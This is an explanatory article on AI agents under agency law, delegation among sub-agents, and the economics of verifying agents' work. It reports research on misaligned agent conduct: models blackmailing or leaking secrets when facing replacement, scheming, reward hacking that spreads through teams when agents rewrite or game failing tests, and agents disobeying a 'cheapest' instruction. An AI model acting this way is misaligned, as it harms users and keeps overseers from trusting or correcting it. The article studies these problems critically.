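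Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users could be good service if they have only said "find me a flight". They may well want better seats, and Priyanshu and colleagues measured prices, not satisfaction. A price gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The researchers suggest that it may have interpreted "cheapest" as the cheapest that suits someone with that much money. But the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the evidence of serious disobedience comes mostly from one model.

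Setting a price limit, such as "under $200", worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Priyanshu and colleagues did not test whether it helps to tell an agent to ignore signs of wealth. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment with Amazon sellers, where telling a model which factors to prioritise changed its choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* distinguishes this from getting a model to disregard a preference it already has. For now, a user is probably safer stating a price limit than asking the agent to ignore signs of wealth.

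The effect of withholding part of the user's profile depended on which part was withheld. Blocking the financial part nearly eliminated the gap, but blocking the employment part raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Agents that had no profile could still infer wealth from emails. With a full inbox of ten emails, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as with the profile. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, its gap reached $248, more than with the profile. The researchers think a tight limit makes agents focus on money, since Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of these trials. A user would find it easier to hide an "income" field than every email that mentions a pension.

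An agent that looks up a user's finances doesn't necessarily act on them. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials, but its gap for flights was only $13. The invented users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may have exaggerated the gaps. Still, the system prompt was neutral and no seller was paying for influence, so the steering most likely came from the models' training.

### What a human agent owes

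A human travel agent who is told to buy the cheapest ticket can't choose a $336 one just because the client looks rich. Agents must follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority, which includes implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight. The agent can choose the courier, but one who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. The principal may also be bound by an agent's apparent authority. If a firm gives someone the title and business cards of a vice-president, a supplier may be able to hold the firm to a contract that the vice-president had no permission to sign.

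An agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty even in matters the instructions don't cover. The agent may not profit secretly from a deal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. If an agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, the $1,000 saved belongs to the principal. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to list every way an agent might take advantage.

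Agents must also tell the principal what they know the principal would want to know, including any conflict of interest. They have reason to be open with outsiders too, because an agent who hides that they are acting for someone else can become personally liable on the contract. The principal keeps the right to give new instructions and to end the agent's authority.

Developers can turn many of these duties into software requirements. For example, they can require a coding agent to ask about ambiguous instructions, stay within a budget, report every file it changed and keep customer data confidential. Kolt discusses requiring AI agents to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest. He also suggests presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user. The manager keeps the right of control through revocable permissions.

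However, software can't cover the extra $50, because only a person or company can have a duty to pay. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) therefore considers treating the company that provides the AI agent as the customer's legal agent. Unlike a program, a company can agree to act for someone and pay damages.

*AI Agents are not ready* takes the harsher view that current AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care or obedience. The wealth experiment supports this only in part, because most of the capable models kept to a price limit.

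Staying loyal to a principal is harder when the agent deals with other people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that negotiate with vendors or screen their principal's email. The other person may flatter the agent, press it for information or invent a deadline. Developers have mostly trained and tested agents to help whoever is talking to them, so an agent can score well on a standard test of helpfulness by giving way to its principal's opponent.

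### Why the usual controls are weaker

Lawyers and economists have traditionally relied on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control agents. Kolt argues that each works less well on AI agents. Incentives don't work because an AI agent doesn't want money and often fails through lack of competence.

AI agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly and at scale, and may pursue a goal in surprising ways. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking people to check systems built to outperform people. But detailed logs help, and Kolt notes that researchers can also run experiments on an AI agent that nobody could run on an employee.

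Enforcement against a human agent means dismissal, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. Only dismissal applies readily to an AI agent, and Kolt notes that even this may be costly if a business depends on the agent, and may fail if the agent can resist being shut down. The manager can cancel an ordinary coding agent's subscription in a minute, but the shop still doesn't get its money back. Enforcement aimed at companies has a better chance of working because they care about fines and reputation.

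Kolt proposes three principles for governing AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility would include identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time tracking, activity logs, and outside auditors' access to the underlying models. Liability would fall on the companies and people best able to prevent a harm or pay for it afterwards. A company's access to safety-test results and its power to change the agent's design would both count in deciding whether it is liable.

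Agency law requires more skill from specialists, so a specialised payment agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general coding agent. Kolt worries that large developers would then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

Inclusivity means that agents should serve wider social interests as well as the user's. An agent running an online business, for example, shouldn't raise profits through unfair price discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the agent's training. They think this may breach the duty of loyalty, since the user pays more because of the developer's values. In their view, agents should put the principal first unless doing so would break the law. Their rule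 is easier to apply than Kolt's, but it would permit harmful conduct that is not yet illegal. Kolt leaves open who should decide how much the wider interests count.

### Developers as shadow principals

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, thinks agency law is worst at handling the developer's role. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), she uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Stocker and Lehr had used the phrase more broadly. Lee describes the developer's influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. A developer doesn't choose a particular user's flight, but how it trains the agent may determine whether the agent treats a pension statement as a reason to recommend business class.

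Agency law has rules for principals who appoint an agent together, but Lee argues that it lacks adequate tools for a company that keeps influencing an agent while the agent purports to act for someone else. She would adapt the law to cover such companies rather than abandon it.

Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the values they already train for, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The user who asked for an item under $500 and got it for $450 received help and saw no sign of harm, so only a duty of loyalty makes the missing $25 a wrong. Training alone may not be enough, because a deployer can write a system prompt that favours certain sellers. The duty would have to bind the deployer too, and the user would need to be told about any commission.

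Disclosure also matters to the businesses that agents deal with. Some bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant may want to refuse these bots but welcome an agent booking for a regular customer, and it can't tell the two apart unless the agent reveals whom it represents.

Riedl and Desai worry less about agents that make mistakes while shopping. Payment systems reject purchases beyond the user's credit limit, and a bank can often reverse a transaction that the user didn't authorise. These safeguards do little against disloyalty, because a user who never learns of the $425 offer has no reason to complain.

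### Whether another body of law fits better

Agency law assumes that the agent is a person who can be held responsible. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority, because the agent is then responsible. If the agent is software, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, concludes that agency law stops being useful in the very cases where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Matthew Oliver adds that a rule tying liability to control would reward operators for controlling their agents less.

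Kolt avoids part of this objection by drawing principles from agency law without claiming that courts should apply it directly to software. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose another answer, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker. They would treat AI systems as agents without legal personality, whose conduct the law could attribute to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

Courts can apply negligence law without deciding what an AI agent is, because the test is whether a person or company failed to take reasonable care. Agency law similarly makes principals liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising their agents. But negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

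Product liability focuses on whether the product was defective, and therefore on the developer. That suits a fault that recurs across many customers, such as a habit of rewriting failing tests, but is less suited to a single misunderstanding of one shop's code. American courts also generally don't let businesses recover purely financial losses through product liability.

Both alternatives handle ordinary mistakes better than agency law does, but neither handles divided loyalty well. A shopping agent that picks the $450 offer may be working exactly as its deployer intended, without any defect or carelessness. The rule against secret profits fits that case much better.

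### Who pays for the double charges

Suppose the manager merges the 600 lines, the fix fails, and the failure costs the shop $2,000 in staff time, bank fees and lost business. The shop must also return the duplicate payments, since it took the customers' money. The legal approach determines whether the shop can recover the $2,000 from the company that provides the coding agent.

| Approach | Who would bear the $2,000 | Main point in dispute |
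|---|---|---|
| The coding agent is the shop's tool | The shop | Whether the contract promises compensation |
| The provider is the shop's legal agent | The provider, if it breached a duty | Whether the manager accepted the work by merging it |
| Negligence | The careless party, or both in shares | Whether the review and the agent's design showed reasonable care |
| Product liability | Probably the shop | Whether a court would compensate a purely financial loss |
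| Kolt's proposal | The party best able to prevent or pay for the harm | What each side knew and could have changed |

The first row is closest to current American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Between two businesses, the contract usually matters most, and software contracts commonly limit what the provider has to pay.

If the provider counted as the shop's agent, the provider's lawyers would argue that the manager approved the code by merging it. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* notes that a customer may ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so a manager who hadn't read the code could deny having approved its faults. But a court might decide that someone who merges 600 unread lines has knowingly taken the risk. Ratification also concerns acts the agent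 had no permission to perform. The manager asked for a payment fix, so the better complaint is that the provider did the job carelessly.

Under negligence or Kolt's proposal, the result would depend on what the provider and the shop had each done. The shop would have a good case for passing the loss on to the provider if the provider knew from its own safety tests that the agent sometimes rewrites failing tests and hadn't warned customers. The shop's case would be weak if it had turned off its usual review for payment code.

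The position would change if a payment company had secretly paid the provider to steer the shop towards its service. A human agent who took such a commission would normally have to hand it over under the duty of loyalty, even if the new code never charged anyone twice.

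## What changes when AI agents delegate to other agents?

The manager may never deal directly with the agent that writes the payment fix. In many systems, a coordinating agent splits the request into parts and gives them to other agents, called sub-agents. For the double charges, it might ask one sub-agent to find the cause in the logs, another to change the code and another to write tests. The coordinator combines their results into a pull request and writes a summary for the manager. The coordinator is both the manager's agent and the sub-agents' principal. A sub-agent that delegates part of its job becomes a principal too.

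Splitting a task lets several sub-agents work at the same time, each with its own context window, which is the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Models often perform worse as this window fills up. But the coordinator saves space in its own window only because it doesn't read everything its sub-agents read, so it depends on their reports much as the manager depends on the coordinator's summary.

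### What goes missing at a handover

Suppose that this time the manager does mention the wholesale customers' repeat orders. The coordinator shortens the request to "prevent duplicate charges", and the sub-agent blocks those orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sub-agent may act with credentials that identify the system it runs on but not the person who made the request. The payment system would then accept the change as authorised, although the manager never authorised it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents with different office roles and found that they also failed to delegate when the job required it, or delegated steps in the wrong order.

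In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how delegation affected accuracy on simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books. A model either searched the web itself or passed questions to copies of itself, which could search but returned only their final answers. Delegation made little difference on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, average accuracy was 75% when the model searched for itself, 66% when it had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate.

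Some requests changed when agents delegated them. One question concerned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 told its sub-agent to look up the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but did not answer the user's question.

Other information was lost as sub-agents reported to the coordinator. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for agents that had to delegate. A single agent can see that a page is blocked and try another, but a coordinator may never find out. Telling sub-agents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth figures from 35% to 44%, but lowered another model's from 73% to 64%. The four models date from 2025, and one of them usually did better when it had to delegate, so these losses are not inevitable.

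### How small losses compound

Even a chain of one coordinator and one sub-agent has four handovers, two on the way down and two on the way back. If each preserves the manager's intent 95% of the time, the chance that it survives all four is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Darapaneni and colleagues give the formula for the share of the original intent lost after *k* handovers, 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*, where ε is the share of the remaining intent lost at each handover. If each handover loses 3%, ten handovers lose about 26% of the original intent.

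The 81% figure assumes that every handover is equally risky and that nobody recovers what was lost in an earlier handover. A real chain can do better if, for example, the sub-agent changing the code notices the wholesale accounts and asks about them. It can also do worse if a vague request makes every later handover harder.

Checks reduce the loss of intent if they lead to corrections. If a check after each handover corrected four out of five distortions, the loss per handover would fall from 5% to 1%, and the intent would survive all four handovers about 96% of the time. One equally good check at the end would also give about 96%, if the checker had the manager's original request. A checker that has only the coordinator's shortened version will approve code that blocks the wholesale orders.

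Checks also help less when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their separate copies of the code the same name. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which teams of independent agents made 17.2 times as many errors as a single agent, and teams with a central coordinator made 4.4 times as many. The coordinator evidently caught many errors, but sending everything through a coordinator also creates a bottleneck, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

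Another approach limits the damage a distorted instruction can do, though it doesn't make misunderstandings less common. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on no more authority than it received. For example, the sub-agent reading the payment logs doesn't need permission to issue refunds.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents may carry out any instruction that doesn't break a clear safety rule, and so pass small misunderstandings down the chain. It proposes that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person. This would help with the wholesale orders, but every question uses some of the human attention that delegation was supposed to save.

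### Do sub-agents have interests of their own?

Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies to these chains because they combine hidden information with conflicting goals. In their account, some relevant information stays with the sub-agents because they receive material, such as files and search results, that the coordinator doesn't automatically see. To be fully informed, the coordinator would have to process every step of every sub-agent's work, which takes a lot of compute and may not fit in its context window.

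As evidence that an agent's goals can conflict with its principal's, the paper cites experiments in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. It defines scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an aim the principal doesn't share. When a sub-agent secretly works against its instructions, the paper classifies the problem as hidden action. When a sub-agent behaves well only until it has gained trust and wider permissions, the paper classifies the problem as hidden information about what sort of agent it is.

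They answer the objection that language models may not be the rational maximisers of economic theory. They say rationality is a useful simplification that suits language models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. This doesn't follow, because a model trained with rewards need not pursue them afterwards, as the experiments with offers of money suggested.

They have a stronger reply to the idea that better technology will let coordinators see everything. A coordinator that read all its sub-agents' material would lose much of the benefit of delegating. But they go too far in suggesting that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring required no resources. Sub-agents can also save time by working in parallel.

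Rauba and colleagues are least convincing on remedies. They respond to critics who doubt that economists' solutions will work on AI systems by proposing restrictions on what agents can do and incentives to act in the principal's interest. Restrictions clearly work on software, but incentives require something the sub-agent wants, and they don't identify what that is. They also concede that the idea of a contract is ill-defined for language models. Their evidence of scheming is mostly about models scheming against people, and they present scheming against a coordinating agent as a future possibility.

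A group of agents can fail its principal when none of them is scheming. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats hidden information and poor coordination as two sources of the same agency loss, and recent experiments have found large losses even among agents that share a goal.

### When every agent does only its own part

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

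The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

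Teams of agents let more sepsis cases go untreated than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A manager therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how the same team did on a different task.

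Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. The coding agents kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. The researchers then tried several remedies. These are the results for the sepsis task, averaged over the five models:

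| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 | 76% |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

One of the eight coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Telling all eight that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious within their own parts of the program.

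The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains in the middle column. The percentages on the right are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents tested the program and which ignored it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and the combined remedy left one model 8 points short. The results also cover only Claude models.

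### How cheating spreads

In the sepsis teams, agents overlooked one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also copy one another's cheating. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Every agent received a programming task with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and allowed agents to stop and report the problem.

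When agents running on the main model, GPT-5.6-luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier work that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Many software teams have a similar rule that code must pass automated tests before it can be merged.

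Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code available to copy. Removing rejected code from the record might therefore help, but he has not yet tested this.

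The timing of a warning also matters. After an honest agent posted one in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already listed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, cheating spread from one planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

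These rates don't show how common cheating is in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem contained a test that honest code had to fail. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. It also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

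### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in the sepsis and cheating experiments worked for a single principal. *Worse Together* (2026) studied groups of users who share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a queue of code changes waiting to be merged. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios and five models, teams produced worse results for the users as a group in all four settings. In two settings, teams collapsed completely if their agents couldn't exchange messages.

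In one setting, agents arranged a food order, restaurant booking or trip for a group. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. An agent shared by the whole group met this request about twice as often as a team of agents that could message each other.

The teams often failed because an agent placed the order before reading the messages sent to it. In at least 94% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in the text that agent was working from only 47% to 67% of the time, because agents could order with messages still unread. When the researchers reran Claude Opus 5 teams that had failed once, the teams succeeded 46% of the time. The rate was 73% when the ordering system made the agent read its messages first. Letting only a lead agent place the order produced a rate of 47%, about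 the same as rerunning the teams unchanged, presumably because the lead could also order too early.

An agent that serves several users has several principals, as the shopping agent did when a seller's commission distorted its choice. Sharing an agent works better in *Worse Together* because the users mostly want the same thing, an order that suits everyone, and the paper scores how well the group does. A buyer and a seller would still have good reason to use separate agents.

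### What the manager can learn from a summary

Suppose the coordinator reports that the double charges have stopped, all tests pass and its sub-agents found no other problems. The manager can check some of this without trusting any agent in the chain. If the summary names a test that replays a past double charge, the manager can run it, and can confirm the list of changed files just as easily.

A report of "no other problems" is much weaker evidence. On average, only 27% of the ordinary sepsis teams' runs included an agent that noticed the program was failing patients. In the other runs, even a complete and honest summary would have omitted the failure, because no agent had noticed it. The manager therefore needs to know whether any agent ran the whole payment process, and on what data.

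The summary also can't show whether the sub-agents received the right task. To check that, the manager should read the instructions the coordinator gave them. These are usually much shorter than the code or the logs, and they would show that the request no longer included the wholesale customers.

Agreement among sub-agents isn't very reassuring either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A summary of the sub-agents' consensus may therefore leave out the fact that should have decided the matter.

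Checking each sub-agent separately would not solve this. Suppose one sub-agent makes the payment service refuse a second attempt at the same charge within a minute, and another makes the checkout retry failed payments after 20 seconds. Both changes do what the coordinator asked and pass their own tests, but the payment service will refuse every retry because it comes too soon.

Checking each job separately is more useful when the jobs barely depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search open-source software for security flaws, and an agent that missed a flaw didn't undermine the other agents' findings. The parts of a payment system depend on each other, so someone has to test them together. The agents' behaviour also depends on the group, since the model that cheated 7% of the time alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. To know how a team behaves,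 a manager has to test it with its actual shared record and division of work, and test it again when either changes.

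## Why might checking work become scarcer than doing it?

Somebody who understands payments has to spend time testing a team of agents, reading the coordinator's instructions and reviewing the final code. Agents' work keeps getting cheaper, but that person's time doesn't. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around this difference. They argue that as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, gets closer, growth will depend less on how much intelligence is available than on how much of its output people can verify.

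### Two costs

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes to have an agent do the task. It equals the task's complexity divided by compute times knowledge:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H is the task's complexity, roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to do it well. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a firm's own records. Because computing power and knowledge are multiplied together, doubling both cuts the cost to a quarter.

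The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to establish that the agent did the right thing. It equals the checker's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the checker's experience:

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

The feedback delay, t_fb, is how long it takes to find out whether the work is good. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Experience, S_nm, makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

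Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole delay because whoever approves the work remains responsible until any error comes to light. A reviewer who approves the payment fix in an hour doesn't spend the next six months watching it, but the formula still counts those months. The result is closer to the cost of being responsible for the work than to the cost of reviewing it.

Firms can buy more compute within months, but people take years to gain experience. In the model, the cost to automate therefore falls fast, while the cost to verify falls slowly or rises.

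### Ten tasks

In the model, a task is automatable if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It is checkable if verifying it costs less than a budget, B, the most anyone would pay for that check. These two tests divide all work into four zones.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks of equal size. Agents can do seven affordably, people can afford to check five, and four are in both groups.

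| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents can do it affordably** | Safe Industrial Zone: 4 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 3 tasks |
| **Agents can't do it affordably** | Human Artisan Zone: 1 task | Pure Tacit Zone: 2 tasks |

For the online shop, the safe zone might include fixing the layout of a web page, since anyone can see whether the fix worked. Rewriting the payment system might be in the risk zone. Repairing a broken card reader could be artisan work, since an agent can't do it but a single test purchase is enough to check the repair. Choosing which business to enter next could belong in the tacit zone.

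The model summarises such a table with four numbers:

- Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably, here 0.7.
- Human measurability, m_H, is the share that people can check affordably, here 0.5.
- The verifiable share, s_v, is the share in both groups, here 0.4.
- The measurability gap, Δm, is m_A − m_H, here 0.2.

In the table, three tasks in ten are automatable and uncheckable, but the gap is only 0.2 because people can check the card reader repair. That raises m_H and narrows the gap, even though it doesn't help anyone check payment code. In general, the gap equals the share of tasks in the risk zone minus the share in the artisan zone.

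Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the gap can even be negative. They still use the gap as their main measure of danger because it approaches the size of the risk zone as agents become able to do everything.

Suppose agents improve until they can do nine of the ten tasks, including all five that people can check. The gap is now 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the share of tasks that agents can do but people can't check is also 0.4. The two are equal because no tasks remain in the artisan zone, where people can check the work but agents can't do it.

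The gap has doubled, but the number of uncheckable tasks that agents can do has risen only from three to four, because people could already check one of the two tasks that agents newly took over. Uncheckable tasks have barely grown as a share of everything agents can do, from 3/7 (43%) to 4/9 (44%). A widening gap can therefore make the change look more alarming than it is.

### Why a firm would skip the check

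Firms can still use agents for work they can't afford to check, and they often gain by doing so. Suppose a software company sells payment code to many shops. As in the earlier example, a careful review of one change costs $300 and cuts the expected loss from $2,000 to $500, a saving of $1,500. But if the company's contracts leave it with only 10% of any loss, the review saves the company just $150, so it does better by skipping the review. The shops and their customers then bear $1,800 of expected losses instead of $450. The review pays for itself only if the company bears at least 20% of the losses.

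Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues name this one the "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty work looks like good work when it arrives. A steel mill's smoke is easy to tell apart from its steel, but code with a hidden security flaw can pass the same tests as sound code. They calculate the amount of such work as

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

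L_a is the total amount of work agents do. τ (tau) is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely agents do what people intend. In this formula, s_v is the verified share of the agents' work, not of all tasks. If each of the seven automatable tasks takes 100 hours of agent time, people can't check 300 of the 700 hours. With alignment at 0.9, 30 of those 300 hours produce work that looks useful but isn't what anyone wanted. After agents expand to nine tasks, 40 of the 900 hours produce such work.

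Competition adds to the problem. Customers who can't tell verified work from unverified work tend to buy whichever is cheaper, so careful firms lose business. A company that discovers a new kind of failure and publishes a test for it also bears the whole cost of the discovery, while its rivals can use the test for free. If enough firms cut back on checking, the result is what the paper calls a "hollow economy", in which measured output grows quickly but much of it is of little use.

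The paper proposes making firms bear more of the losses through liability rules and compulsory insurance. This raises B, the amount a firm is willing to spend on checking. Some of this is happening voluntarily. In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an agent that outside insurers could cover, after a certification process that included simulated attacks. Such insurance depends on records of how agents fail, so the paper also recommends that governments require standard incident reports and auditable logs.

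### Where future checkers come from

The supply of experienced checkers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing it, often as juniors on routine tasks, and that these are the tasks agents take over first. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience grows with hours of practice, either on the job (T_m) or in simulations (T_sim), and fades at a rate d. It settles at

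S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose a developer practises for 800 hours a year and loses 20% of accumulated experience annually. Their experience levels off at 800 / 0.2 = 4,000 hours. If agents take over half the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls to 2,000 hours. At the same wage, every task then costs twice as much to verify, and some tasks that people could previously afford to check move into the risk zone.

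The paper's main evidence is a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This fits the first half of the argument, that fewer juniors are getting practice, but the study didn't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking.

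The second half depends on the equation's assumption that people gain experience by doing the work but not by checking it. In the model, a junior who spends all year finding faults in agents' code gains no experience. That seems too pessimistic, and the paper's own advice to companies is to rotate juniors through supervised checking and show them past failures.

Simulated practice is the other proposed replacement. *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), an MIT Sloan press release about the research, suggests that AI could compress years of work experience into months, but the paper offers no measurements to support that estimate. The paper also acknowledges that simulations can bring people up to the edge of current knowledge but not beyond it, because agents could automate any task that can be simulated perfectly.

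Senior experts have a different problem, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". Suppose a reviewer rejects the payment fix and comments that it blocks wholesale customers' repeat orders. Developers can use that comment to train the next agent, which may then need less help from the reviewer. Experts as a group might earn more by withholding such explanations, but an expert who refuses alone just loses the fee, because somebody else will supply the data.

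This hurts the reviewer's future income, but it doesn't necessarily make checking scarcer. The reviewer could already check the task, so the task moves into the safe zone once agents learn to do it, as the card reader repair would. The comment may also help other people check similar work. Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting rejected drafts, near misses and reports on past failures because they make work easier to verify. The curse threatens oversight mainly if falling pay leads experts to leave or stop practising.

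### How much of the conclusion is built in

The model organises an argument, and nobody has estimated it on data. It takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of compute as given. The paper cites studies to illustrate the mechanisms, but doesn't count how many real tasks fall in each zone or measure how fast either cost is changing. The prediction that the gap will widen therefore follows from assuming that compute grows and experience shrinks. Even on those assumptions, more compute stops widening the gap once agents can do everything. After that, the gap widens only if people become able to check less.

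Some results depend on the choice of formula. The model has alignment decay as the gap widens, and settle at

τ = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

where T_nm is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking agents, and η (eta) is how easily agents drift from what people want. With T_nm at 0.1 and η at 1, the gap of 0.2 in the first ten-task example gives an alignment of 0.33. The gap of 0.4 in the second gives 0.20. That is a steep fall, given that the unchecked share of agents' work rose by less than two percentage points. If the gap is zero or negative, the model predicts perfect alignment in the long run, however many tasks remain in the risk zone. The size of the risk zone would have been a better measure to use here.

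The paper is also inconsistent about how experience affects the cost of checking. In the junior-loop argument, losing experience makes checking more expensive. Elsewhere, the paper allows wages to rise faster than experience, in which case gaining experience makes checking more expensive. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 1.4 times as much. Both effects are plausible, since the first depends on how much expertise the economy has and the second on what a top expert charges. But the paper uses the same symbol for experience in both cases and doesn't work out which effect is stronger.

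A more basic difficulty is how the model defines verification. Once a check can be measured, for example by an automated test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Only checks that nobody has managed to measure still count as human verification. Suppose the shop writes a test that replays every past double charge, which saves the reviewer an hour per change. Checking now takes less time in the ordinary sense, but the model counts that hour as execution, and the checks it still counts as verification are no easier than before.

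This makes it partly true by definition that human verification resists automation. The manager needs to know how much checking is left over and whether that amount is growing, which the definition doesn't establish. Ten remaining minutes of judgement per change could limit the shop's output or hardly affect it, depending on how many changes arrive.

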